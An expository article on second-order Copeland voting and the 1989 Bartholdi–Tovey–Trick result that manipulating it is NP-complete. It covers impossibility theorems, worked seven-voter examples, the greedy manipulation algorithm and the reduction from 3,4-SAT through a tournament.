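# Second-order Copeland voting and computational difficulty as a protection against election manipulation

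## Strategic voting, ranked ballots and computational difficulty

Second-order Copeland voting chooses a winner from ballots on which each voter ranks all the candidates. It compares the candidates two at a time and counts how many of these contests each one wins. If candidates tie, it favours the one whose defeated opponents won the most contests in total. Chess federations break tournament ties in much the same way.

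Second-order Copeland is known in voting theory because of *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989). Voters can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that under second-order Copeland, working out how to do this belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method, even for a voter who has seen every other ballot. They argued that a rule voters can exploit in principle might therefore be safe in practice.

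### Ranked ballots and dishonest ones

A ranked ballot lists all the candidates from best to worst, with no ties. The full list of ballots in an election is called its profile, and a voting rule is a procedure for choosing a winner, or a set of tied winners, from a profile. Under plurality, the most familiar rule, the candidate ranked first on the most ballots wins, and lower rankings have no effect.

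Other rules use the whole ranking, and some do so through pairwise contests. Candidate a wins the contest against candidate b if more voters rank a above b than b above a. A candidate who wins every such contest is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose that three voters submit the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one can still choose different winners on a profile like this.

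*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter by Conitzer and Walsh, opens with a plurality election among candidates a, b and c, in which ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically. Voter 1 will put a first and voter 2 will put b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a, and knows (or strongly suspects) how the other two will vote. If voter 3 votes honestly, each candidate gets one first place, and the tie goes to a, voter 3's least favorite. If voter 3 puts b first instead, b wins by two votes to one.

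Manipulation means casting a ballot that differs from one's true ranking in order to get a result one prefers. The term is technical and implies no blame, and people disagree about whether the practice does any harm. *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) mentions a familiar example, the Americans who preferred Ralph Nader in the 2004 presidential election but did not vote for him.

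### Two impossibility theorems

Voter 3's opening looks like a defect of plurality, or of the alphabetical tie-break, so one might hope to find a better rule without such openings. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed an existing conjecture that the search is hopeless for every significant voting system that leaves nothing to chance. Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, published an independent proof in 1975. In the form that Conitzer and Walsh give it, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that always return exactly one winner, in elections with at least three candidates, where voters may hold any ranking whatever. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

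- It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favourite wins under every profile.
- It is imposing: some candidate cannot win under any profile.
- It is manipulable: in some profile, some voter can gain by a dishonest ballot.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule of the first or second kind, which leaves manipulable ones.

The theorem requires at least three candidates. With two, majority voting is immune to manipulation, because nobody gains by voting for the candidate they like less. Bartholdi and colleagues omit this condition when they quote the theorem, but this does not affect their argument, since the elections they construct have many candidates. Restricting voters' preferences can also prevent manipulation. Suppose that the candidates lie along a left–right line and each voter likes them less the further they lie from that voter's favourite on either side. Then, with an odd number of voters,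 electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie, though a society cannot require its members to have such preferences.

A voting rule that uses a lottery can ensure that voters never gain by lying, but Gibbard showed in 1977 that any such rule must amount to a random draw among very crude rules. In each of these, either a single voter's ballot decides the outcome or only two candidates can win.

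That leaves the demand for exactly one winner, which several theorists have found unreasonable. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) gives the simplest case, in which there are two candidates and two voters, each with a different favourite. A rule that must name one winner from these ballots alone has to favour either a voter or a candidate. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors thought the assumption "rather restrictive and unnatural", and his *Manipulation of social choice functions* (1976) proved an impossibility theorem for rules that may return ties. As Bartholdi and colleagues use it, the theorem is that a rule is manipulable if it is neutral (treats all candidates alike), is anonymous (treats all voters alike) and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

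When a rule allows ties, a voter has to compare sets of winners. One cautious convention counts a set as better than another only if the voter considers each of its members at least as good as every member of the other. Brandt shows that under this convention, and with strictly ranked ballots, some rules resist manipulation. One of them elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares all the candidates tied. That rule is neutral and anonymous, but it is so indecisive that few electorates could use it. Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins, can be manipulated even under this convention. For second-order Copeland, Bartholdi and colleagues observe that a candidate order fixed in advance can break any remaining ties. The rule is then no longer neutral, but it has a single winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it directly.

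A rule counts as manipulable if there is even one possible profile in which a voter could get a better result by voting insincerely. Neither theorem shows how common such profiles are or gives a voter in one a method for finding a ballot that would achieve this.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

The obvious way for a voter who knows the other ballots to find the best strategic vote is to try every possible ranking, work out who would win with each, and keep the one with the best result. Five candidates give 120 rankings and ten give about 3.6 million, which a computer can easily check. Twenty give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 77 years. With twenty-five candidates, it would need about 490 million years. Computational difficulty therefore cannot protect an election with few candidates if the rule's winner is easy to compute,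 because a manipulator can test every ranking.

With more candidates, the difficulty depends on whether there is a shortcut. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as one if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input of an n³ algorithm multiplies the work by eight. With an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single item to the input doubles the work. Theorists call polynomial-time algorithms "efficient", although one that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers.

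The larger class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" is easy to check given the evidence. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Are there 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another? Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check every pair quickly, but nobody knows a method for finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

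A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, any fast method for B also gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that manipulating an election is hard, one therefore translates a problem already believed to be hard into a manipulation problem, not the reverse. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, from colouring maps to planning a travelling salesman's route, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for all.

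The standard starting point for reductions is 3-SAT, a puzzle in logic. Its ingredients are variables, each of which may be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or "not x". A clause joins three literals with "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true. A formula joins clauses with "and", so it holds only if every clause does. Here is a small one:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z)

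The problem is to decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the whole formula true. Setting x to true and y to false works here, whatever z is, because x makes the first and third clauses true and "not y" makes the second true. Setting x to false and both y and z to true fails, because all three literals in the last clause are then false. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, which can be checked by hand, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰. Changing a variable to make one clause true also often makes another false.

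Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem, and nobody has proved that there is none. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow, like most of his colleagues, believes that none exists. Every claim that an NP-complete problem is hard depends on that belief being correct.

In 1989, Bartholdi and colleagues contrasted tractable problems with those that "require exponential time". But in October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for n variables, ignoring a polynomial factor. This eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every positive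 c, but it still outgrows every polynomial. NP-completeness concerns polynomial time, so the election results still hold. Would-be manipulators have not gained a practical tool either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

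### The 1989 proposal

In 1989, Bartholdi and colleagues proposed computational difficulty as a new standard for judging voting rules. They wanted a rule to be "easy to use but hard to abuse", meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the winner but finding a successful manipulation is provably difficult. The difficulty they could prove was NP-completeness, which they acknowledged guarantees only that some cases are hard. They compared the aim to cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended reader to decipher but hard for an eavesdropper. Hannu Nurmi had earlier suggested grading rules by how much a manipulator needs to know. Bartholdi and colleagues instead assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot, and considered only the time needed to process them.

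Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also wrote two companion papers on other ways computation can affect an election. One, also from 1989, concerns voting rules under which the winner is hard to compute. In 1876 Lewis Carroll, the mathematician who wrote the *Alice* books, proposed electing the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, meaning the one who would need the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to win every pairwise contest. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding Carroll's winner is NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem in NP. This kind of difficulty is a poor protection against fraud, because it can prevent anyone from working out who won. The problem may be less severe in practice. Faliszewski and colleagues report that simple polynomial-time algorithms find Carroll's winner in nearly all randomly generated elections, provided that the number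 of voters grows faster than the square of the number of candidates.

The other companion paper, published in 1992, is about control, in which an organiser changes the structure of an election while every ballot stays honest. The organiser might add or remove candidates, add or remove voters, or split either group to create a preliminary round. Plurality resists some kinds of control but not others. An organiser who knows all the votes can compute in polynomial time which voters to add or remove so that a favoured candidate wins, but the same problem for candidates is NP-hard. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that manipulating the single transferable vote, a rule used in public elections, by voting dishonestly is NP-complete.

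### The question a manipulator has to answer

Proving that manipulation is difficult requires an exact definition of the problem. Bartholdi and colleagues called theirs "Existence of a Winning Preference". The input is a set of candidates, one distinguished candidate c, and the ballots of all voters except the manipulator. The question is whether the manipulator can add a ballot that makes c win.

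If the rule's winner is easy to compute, this question is in NP, because a proposed ballot can be checked by adding it to the others and running the rule to see whether c wins. For plurality the question is trivial, since the manipulator need only put c first and look at the result. When ties are possible, sharing first place and winning outright are different goals, and a rule might be harder to manipulate for one than for the other. Fixing a tie-breaking order in advance removes the ambiguity.

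The formal question does not refer to lying or to the manipulator's preferences, but it can be used to determine whether a lie would help. The manipulator first works out who would win if they voted honestly, then asks the question once for each candidate they truly prefer to that winner. If the answer is "yes" for any of them, some lie gives the manipulator a better result, since the honest ballot elects somebody else. In the plurality election above, a wins if voter 3 votes honestly. Voter 3 cannot make c win, because even with voter 3's support c has one first place out of three, and the tie goes to a. Voter 3 can make b win, and prefers b to a. With m candidates, the manipulator asks the question at most m − 1 times, so a fast method for answering it is also a fast method for finding the best available manipulation.

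Hardness needs a separate argument, because deciding whether the manipulator can make c win could be difficult only in elections where the manipulator gains nothing from c's victory or has an easier way to get a better result. Bartholdi and colleagues ruled this out for second-order Copeland by choosing the manipulator's true preferences so that c ranks first and the candidate elected by an honest ballot ranks second. Only a win for c would then be an improvement, so deciding whether any dishonest ballot would help is exactly as hard as deciding whether c can win.

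## How second-order Copeland works and why a simple strategy fails on it

Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of pairwise contests a candidate wins. Bartholdi and colleagues define the score as wins minus losses, but the two definitions rank the candidates identically when no contest ends in a draw. With m candidates, someone who wins k contests loses the other m − 1 − k, so their wins minus losses is 2k − (m − 1), which rises with k. Every election below has an odd number of voters, so no contest can end in a draw.

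Draws aside, candidates often finish level, because the score can only be a whole number from 0 to m − 1. The second-order score is a way to separate them. It is the sum of the Copeland scores of the candidates that a given candidate beats. If S(x) is the Copeland score of x, then

S₂(x) = the sum of S(y) over all candidates y that x beats.

A win over a strong candidate therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, but candidates can still tie. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each has one win and a second-order score of 1.

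### Two versions of the rule

The literature uses the name "second-order Copeland" for two rules. Bartholdi and colleagues introduced a rule that elects the candidate with the most wins and uses the second-order score, S₂, only to break ties for the lead. Conitzer and Walsh use the name for a rule that elects the candidate with the highest S₂, regardless of how many wins that candidate has. The 1989 hardness result covers both rules.

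The two versions can disagree. Take six candidates with these results:

- p beats r, s, t and u
- q beats p, r and s
- r beats s, t and u
- s beats t and u
- t beats q and u
- u beats q

Candidate p has four wins, more than anyone else, so p wins under the tie-break version and the second-order score S₂ is not needed. But p lost to q, and p's wins came against weaker candidates. The second-order score of p is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, while q, with only three wins, gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so q wins if the second-order score is used on its own.

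Counting wins minus losses instead of wins is harmless for the Copeland score, and also for the second-order score when it only breaks ties. Candidates who tie with k wins have each beaten exactly k opponents, so subtracting losses turns every S₂ into 2S₂ − k(m − 1), which preserves their order. When the second-order score stands alone, it compares candidates with different numbers of wins, and subtracting losses can make a candidate who lost every contest the winner. Suppose that w beats x and y, and x beats y. If we count wins, the Copeland scores of w, x and y are 2, 1 and 0, their second-order scores are 1, 0 and 0, and w wins. If we count wins minus losses, the Copeland scores are 2, 0 and −2. Then w gets a second-order score of 0 − 2 = −2 for beating x and y, x gets −2 for beating y, and y wins with 0, the empty sum, because y beat nobody. The stand-alone version therefore has to count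 wins only.

### The same formula in chess

Chess tournaments already used this kind of tie-break before Bartholdi and colleagues studied it. They cite the rulebooks of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, and the US Chess Federation, whose tie-breaks they describe as identical to second-order Copeland or minor variants of it. Their example is the American rule for round robins, in which everyone plays everyone. A player scores one point for each win and half a point for each draw. To break a tie, the organisers add up the final scores of the opponents each tied player beat and half the final scores of those the player drew with. A player who beat opponents finishing on 6 and 4 points and drew with one finishing on 5 gets a tie-break score of 6 + 4 + 2.5 = 12.5.

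If no pairwise contests are tied, the second-order Copeland score is the same as the Sonneborn–Berger score used in chess, though the 1989 paper does not use that name. Ties can occur when the number of voters is even, and the two scores then differ because the chess formula counts half of a tied opponent's score, while the 1989 definition counts none of it.

The formula is still in use. According to the US Chess rulebook (2024), Sonneborn–Berger is the most common tie-break for round robins, and if players remain tied, the results of the games between them decide. The US Chess (2026) list of major rule changes doesn't mention tie-breaks. The method in FIDE's *Play-Off and Tie-Break Regulations* (2024) is to multiply the opponent's final score by the points scored against that opponent in each round, then add the results. Since those points are 1, ½ or 0, the sum is the same. A revision effective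 1 March 2026 changed how the calculation treats unplayed games (FIDE, 2026).

FIDE does not require the method, though. Organisers choose an ordered list of tie-breaks from many options, including Sonneborn–Berger. Tata Steel Chess Tournament's *Tiebreak regulations* (2026) list it second for deciding first place in the Challengers group, after the results of the games between the tied players and before the number of games played with Black.

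Many chess events are Swiss tournaments, in which each player meets only some of the others. For these, the first two tie-breaks on US Chess's default list add up the scores of a player's opponents, whether or not the player beat them, though one of the two leaves out some extreme scores. According to the rulebook, Sonneborn–Berger suits a Swiss less well because it gives nothing for a loss, although losing to a strong opponent is more forgivable than losing to a weak one. This objection does not apply to a round robin, where everyone faces the same field. An election on ranked ballots is always a round robin, because the ballots give a result for every pair of candidates.

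### What the rule guarantees

A rule that was hard to manipulate but elected bad candidates would be of little use, so Bartholdi and colleagues also list the merits of second-order Copeland. It is anonymous and neutral, since the result depends only on counts of ballots, not on who cast them or what the candidates are called. It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, which means that if every voter ranks x above y, then y does not win.

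The last two properties follow from the same argument. If x beats y and every candidate y beats, then x has at least one more win than y, so y cannot win under the tie-break version. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so none of the others can win. If all voters prefer x to y, then x beats y, and x also beats every candidate y beats, because any voter who ranks y above a third candidate must rank x above that candidate too.

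The argument also applies to the stand-alone version, with a small addition. Everything that counts towards y's second-order score also counts towards x's, and x's score includes y's wins as well, so x is strictly ahead if y has any wins. If y has none, it scores zero, and with three or more candidates and no drawn contests, somebody always scores more than that. With only two candidates, the stand-alone version fails because the winner has beaten someone with no wins, so both score zero.

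The rule is also easy to compute. With 100 candidates and 10,000 voters, the 4,950 pairwise contests require about 50 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Calculating the second-order scores then takes only a little addition.

### An election with seven voters

Lasisi and Lasisi (2017), in *Improved Heuristic for Manipulation of Second-order Copeland Elections*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Seven voters rank four candidates, best to worst:

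- 3 voters: abcd
- 2 voters: dbca
- 1 voter: dbac
- 1 voter: cdab

Candidate a beats b and c, d beats a and b, and c beats d, all by four votes to three. Candidate b beats c by six to one. So a and d tie with two wins each, while b and c have one each. In the tie-break, candidate a gets one point for b and one for c, a total of 2. Candidate d gets two points for a and one for b, a total of 3, and wins the election.

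That is the worst possible result for the three abcd voters. Suppose that one of them, the manipulator, knows all the other ballots and looks for a better ballot to cast. The other six ballots settle three contests by margins that one more ballot cannot overturn: d beats a and b by four to two, and b beats c by five to one. The other three pairs (a and b, a and c, c and d) are near-tied. The six ballots split three to three on each, so the manipulator's ballot decides them.

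Three contests with two possible results each have eight combinations, so the manipulator's 24 possible ballots fall into eight cases. Four of these are useless because d wins all its contests if the manipulator ranks it above c. The table shows one ballot for each of the other four.

| Manipulator's ballot | Wins of a, b, c, d | Second-order scores of a, b, c, d | Elected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
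| abcd (honest) | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 3 | d |
| cabd | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | c |
| bacd | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | d |
| bcad | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | b, c and d tie |

The ballot cabd is a successful manipulation. It makes c beat a, so c and d tie with two wins each. It also lowers d's tie-break score by one point, because d beat a, which now has one win fewer. Candidate c wins the tie-break by 3 to 2, and the manipulator prefers c to d.

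The manipulator may also try to elect b, whom they prefer to c, by voting bacd. This gives b a win over a and ties b with d on Copeland score. But d has beaten both a and b, so the win that passes from a to b still counts toward d's tie-break score. That score stays at 3 while b's is 2, so d still wins.

Voting bcad does better. The only difference is that c now ranks above a, and the manipulator is trying to help neither of them. This removes a's last win and lowers d's tie-break score to 2. b's tie-break score stays the same because b has beaten both a and c, and the win has moved from one to the other. Now b, c and d are level on both scores. If ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically, b wins, which is a better result for the manipulator than voting cabd.

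Of the 24 ballots, 16 elect d, three elect c and five produce the three-way tie. None elects a. The stand-alone version gives the same results throughout.

Lasisi and Lasisi use the election for a different manipulation, in which the cdab voter switches to acdb and candidate a then wins every contest. This answers the formal question of whether the voter can make candidate a win. But the voter has no reason to cast that ballot, because they prefer d, who wins when everyone votes honestly, to a.

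### A greedy way to fill in a ballot

With four candidates a manipulator can simply try everything, but a long list of candidates calls for a method. Bartholdi and colleagues supply one that works on many well-known rules. They call it Greedy-Manipulation. "Greedy" is the usual word in computer science for an algorithm that takes whatever looks acceptable at each step and never goes back to reconsider. The manipulator chooses a target, the candidate they want to elect, and fills in the ballot from the top:

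1. Put the target in first place.
2. Go to the next empty place. Look among the candidates not yet on the ballot for one who can stand there without overtaking the target, and put that candidate there. If several qualify, any of them will do.
3. Repeat step 2 until the ballot is full. If at some point nobody qualifies, stop and conclude that no ballot can make the target win.

Under the Borda count, for example, a candidate in a four-candidate election gets 4 points for each ballot that ranks them first, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. In the seven-voter election, the six ballots other than the manipulator's give a 14 points, b 16, c 13 and d 17. If the manipulator voted honestly, with the ballot abcd, a would have 18 points, b 19, c 15 and d 18, so b would win, although the manipulator prefers a.

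The algorithm ranks a first, which gives a 18 points. Ranking b second would give b 19 points and put b ahead of a, so the algorithm ranks c second, where it gets only 16. Candidate b goes third and ties with a at 18, which is acceptable if ties are broken alphabetically. Candidate d goes last and also reaches 18. The finished ballot, acbd, elects a. The manipulator has kept their true favourite first and moved the strongest rival down a place, as many people would do by instinct.

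The method is fast. With 25 candidates, it considers at most 24 for second place, 23 for third, and so on, or no more than 300 tests in total.

### When the greedy method is certain to work

Because the algorithm never revises a choice, it could in principle put a harmless-looking candidate in second place and thereby make it impossible for the manipulator's preferred candidate to win. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the voting rule meets two conditions. The conditions use S(P, x), the score that candidate x gets when the manipulator casts ballot P and the other ballots stay fixed.

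The first condition, responsiveness, is that a candidate with the highest score wins. The second, monotonicity, is that moving additional candidates below x on a ballot never lowers x's score. Formally, if every candidate ranked below x on ballot P′ is also below x on ballot P, then S(P′, x) ≤ S(P, x).

The second condition implies that the score of x depends only on which candidates are below x, not on their order. If two ballots have exactly the same candidates below x but in a different order, the condition applies in both directions, so x must have the same score on both.

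This makes step 2 of the algorithm meaningful. When the manipulator considers a candidate for the next place, the lower places are still empty, but everyone else not yet on the ballot will end up below that candidate, and their order does not affect the candidate's score. Conitzer and Walsh therefore tell the manipulator to fill in the rest of the ballot arbitrarily and calculate the score. The target's score is fixed from the start and is as high as any ballot can make it, since everyone else is ranked below.

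The first half of the proof shows that the target wins if the algorithm fills the whole ballot. No candidate scored more than the target when placed, and none of those scores has changed since.

The other half has to show that the algorithm never gives up when there is a ballot that works. Suppose that it has stopped with some candidates left over, none of whom could take the next place, and yet some ballot P′ would make the target c win. Among the leftover candidates, let u be the one whom P′ ranks highest. Now let P be the algorithm's unfinished ballot with u in the next place and the other leftovers below in any order. On P, the candidates below u are exactly the other leftovers. On P′ those candidates are all below u too, possibly with some more. So by monotonicity u scores no more on P than on P′. On P′ the target wins, so there u scores no more than c. And c scores at least as much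 on P, where c is at the top, as on P′. Written as a chain:

S(P, u) ≤ S(P′, u) ≤ S(P′, c) ≤ S(P, c)

So u does not overtake the target on P and could have taken the next place, which contradicts the assumption that nobody could. The argument still holds when an agreed order is used to break ties. If a computer can also calculate the scores in polynomial time, the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

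Four familiar rules meet the conditions:

- Under plurality, the manipulator's ballot adds a point to x if all the other candidates are below x, and otherwise adds nothing.
- Under the Borda count, it adds one point for each candidate below x, plus one.
- Under maximin, the score of x is the number of voters who support x in the pairwise contest where x has the least support. The ballot adds a supporter in the contests against candidates below x and in no others.
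- Under Copeland's rule, the ballot helps x in the contests against candidates below x and hurts x in the rest.

In each case the manipulator can work out the effect on x from the list of candidates below x. Mixing such rules does not protect against manipulation either. Bartholdi and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a third of the Borda score plus a fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score, and the greedy algorithm still works on it. The algorithm also works when one of these scores is used to break ties in another. Copeland's rule with a Borda tie-break looks about as complicated as second-order Copeland, but it is no more resistant to manipulation than plurality.

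### Where the method goes wrong

Second-order Copeland meets the first condition. This is immediate for the stand-alone version, and it holds for the tie-break version if we treat the Copeland score and second-order score as a single score, with the Copeland score compared first. The rule fails the second condition because a candidate's second-order score depends on how many contests other candidates win, and the manipulator can change that by reordering candidates ranked all above or all below that candidate. Conitzer and Walsh identify the same problem.

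In the seven-voter election, for example, candidate c is first on both cabd and cbad, with the same three candidates below, but c's second-order score is 3 with one ballot and 2 with the other. Candidate d is last on both bacd and bcad, and its score is also 3 with one and 2 with the other.

The second of these is enough to make the algorithm fail. Suppose the abcd voter uses the algorithm to try to elect b, with ties again going to the candidate who comes first alphabetically, and the algorithm also tries candidates in alphabetical order. It puts b first, which gives b two wins whatever else is on the ballot. It then puts a second and c third, because each would have only one win there and so could not beat b. That leaves d for last place, but d has two wins, the same as b, and leads on the tie-break by 3 to 2. The algorithm stops and reports that b cannot win, although the ballot bcad would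 have elected b.

Putting candidate a in second place was a mistake because it helped d, who had beaten a and needed a to keep a win. Candidate a was never going to overtake anyone, so the placement did not harm b directly. In the proof, the leftover candidate u is d, the unfinished ballot P is bacd and the successful ballot P′ is bcad. The first link of the chain requires d to score no more on bacd than on bcad. This is false, because d scores 3 on bacd and 2 on bcad.

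Before settling on a candidate for the next place, the algorithm could fill in the rest of the ballot, run the whole election and check that the target wins. This patch works here but not in general. Here, d wins however the ballot continues once a is in second place, so the algorithm would reject a and go on to c. In other cases, the result can depend on how the remaining places are filled. Suppose the target is c, and the manipulator wants to know whether d can safely go second. If the ballot continues as cdab, c wins. If it continues as cdba, the election ends in the three-way tie, which goes to b. With many candidates, there are far too many ways to fill the remaining places to check them all.

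Putting a favoured candidate on top can accidentally improve the scores of rivals. When the manipulator moves c from third place to first, from abcd to cabd, the second-order score of b rises from 1 to 2, because b has beaten c and c now has one more win. Bartholdi and colleagues offer this effect as an intuition for why manipulation is difficult, but that is slightly misleading. As long as no contest ends in a draw, putting the favoured candidate on top never makes them lose an election they would otherwise have won.

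To see why, suppose that c would win from some lower place, and that moving c up past x reverses the contest between them. Under the tie-break version, only c gains a win. Since c already had the most wins or shared the lead, c now leads alone. Under the stand-alone version, c gains as many points as x has wins left. A rival who has beaten c gains one point. If that rival has also beaten x, they lose a point because x has one win fewer. If not, then x has beaten the rival and has at least one win left, so c gains at least as much as the rival does. Candidate x no longer gets points for beating c, so x's score cannot rise. Therefore c still leads or ties for the lead.

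So the first step of the greedy algorithm is still sound here, and a manipulator can always begin by putting the target on top. The only difficulty is ranking the other candidates. The manipulator doesn't have to consider every possible ranking of them, as the 1989 paper suggests, because only the near-tied pairs matter. In the seven-voter election, that left eight cases instead of 24. But with a hundred near-tied pairs that have no candidates in common, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

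That large number does not by itself prove that manipulation is hard. The Borda count also allows an astronomical number of ballots, yet the greedy algorithm needs only a few hundred tests to search them. Although the greedy algorithm fails on second-order Copeland, a cleverer one might succeed. To argue that none can, Bartholdi and colleagues had to show that choosing the winners of the near-tied pairs can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle.

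## The proof that second-order Copeland is NP-complete to manipulate

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that second-order Copeland is hard to manipulate by a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has an assignment that makes it true. Their procedure quickly turns a formula into a set of candidates and a set of ballots, with one voter, the manipulator, still to vote. The manipulator can make a candidate called c win if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

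The proof converts the formula into a round-robin tournament with a few matches left to play, then converts the tournament into an election. The tournament makes the proof easier to follow, because the hard part doesn't involve ballots.

### A puzzle in which every variable appears four times

The puzzle is 3,4-SAT, a restricted form of 3-SAT. Each clause contains three different variables, and each variable appears in exactly four clauses, with or without a "not". If there are m clauses and n variables, the total number of appearances is both 3m and 4n, so 3m = 4n. The number of clauses is therefore a multiple of four. For example, a puzzle with 3 variables has 4 clauses.

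Tovey proved in *A simplified NP-complete satisfiability problem* (1984) that 3-SAT remains NP-complete when each variable appears at most four times. The 1989 proof, which he co-authored, uses the version in which each variable appears exactly four times. Berman, Karpinski and Scott also state his result in that form in *Computational complexity of some restricted instances of 3-SAT*.

Three appearances per variable would be too few, because every such formula has a satisfying assignment. Any k clauses have 3k places, and no variable fills more than three of them, so the clauses contain at least k different variables. By Hall's marriage theorem, every clause can then be given a variable of its own. Setting each of these variables to the value its clause needs makes all the clauses true. With four appearances, the same count guarantees only 3k/4 variables for k clauses, so the argument no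 longer works. However, Berman and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for formulas in which only a fixed number of variables appear four times and the rest appear three times.

Even when variables can appear four times, an unsatisfiable formula must be fairly large. Tovey's original example had 40 clauses, and Berman and colleagues later reduced this to 16. Zhang, Peitl and Szeider (2024), in *Small unsatisfiable k-CNFs with bounded literal occurrence*, combined theoretical arguments with an exhaustive computer search to show that every 3,4-SAT formula with fewer than 16 clauses is satisfiable. Their search found an unsatisfiable 16-clause formula with 12 variables, each appearing exactly four times.

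### A tournament with a few matches left

Suppose that some matches in a round robin have yet to be played, and that second-order Copeland will decide the winner. Can the remaining matches turn out so that a given player, c, finishes first? Bartholdi and colleagues call this problem Tournament Outcome. It is in NP because a computer can quickly add up the scores for any proposed set of results and check whether c wins.

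The reduction turns a formula into a tournament whose players later become the candidates in an election. There is one clause candidate for each clause and one literal candidate for each literal, so a variable x gives two candidates, x and not-x. The tournament also includes c and a number of extra candidates, which are used only to adjust the scores. The open matches are those between a literal and its negation, such as x against not-x. There are n of them, one for each variable, and no candidate plays in more than one.

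After the finished matches, c and all the clause candidates are tied on wins, ahead of everyone else, so the second-order score will decide the tournament. Every clause candidate is exactly 3 points behind c on that score. Each clause candidate has beaten the three literals in its clause and lost to all the other literals.

A clause candidate has no matches left, but it can still gain second-order points. When a literal wins its open match, its Copeland score goes up by one, which adds a point to the second-order score of every candidate that has beaten it. A clause candidate has beaten three literals, so it gains between 0 and 3 points. It draws level with c if all three of its literals win and stays behind otherwise.

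A literal counts as true if it loses its match against its negation. One of x and not-x must lose, so any set of results gives a proper assignment. A clause candidate stays behind c exactly when at least one of its literals loses, which means the clause is true.

The candidate for the clause (x or y or not z) has beaten x, y and not-z. The three open matches involving these variables can end in eight ways, and x, y and not-z all win in only one of them. In that case, x and y count as false and z counts as true, which is the one assignment that makes the clause false. Any of the other seven results leaves the clause candidate at least a point short of c.

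Stopping one clause candidate is therefore easy. The difficulty is that a result which stops one of them can help another. Let K₁ be the candidate for the clause (x or y or z), and K₂ the candidate for (not x or y or z). K₁ has beaten x, y and z, while K₂ has beaten not-x, y and z. If z wins its match, there are four possibilities for the other two:

| Winners, besides z | Points K₁ gains | Points K₂ gains | Leading on second-order score |
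| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 3 | 2 | c and K₁ |
| not-x and y | 2 | 3 | c and K₂ |
| x and not-y | 2 | 1 | c alone |
| not-x and not-y | 1 | 2 | c alone |

Once y and z have both won, neither result of the match between x and not-x is good. If x wins, K₁ catches up with c, and if not-x wins, K₂ does. In terms of the formula, y and z are false, so the first clause is satisfied only if x is true, and the second only if x is false.

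The solution is to have y or z lose. But if y loses, not-y wins, which gives a point to every clause candidate who has beaten not-y. Each variable appears in four clauses, so every open match affects four clause candidates, each of whom also depends on two other matches. Fixing a problem in one place may therefore create another several matches away.

Sometimes no set of results works. The simplest example is the formula with the eight clauses made from x, y and z by negating some, all or none of them. However the three matches end, one of the eight clause candidates has beaten exactly the three winners, and it catches c. This formula uses each variable eight times, so it is not a 3,4-SAT formula, but the 16-clause formula that Zhang and colleagues found gives the same result without using any variable more than four times.

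Candidate c can win outright exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the true literals in a satisfying assignment lose, every clause candidate has beaten at least one loser and gains at most 2 points, so c wins outright. Conversely, if c wins outright, every clause candidate must have beaten at least one loser, so setting the losing literals to true satisfies the formula. Deciding whether c can win outright is therefore at least as hard as 3,4-SAT.

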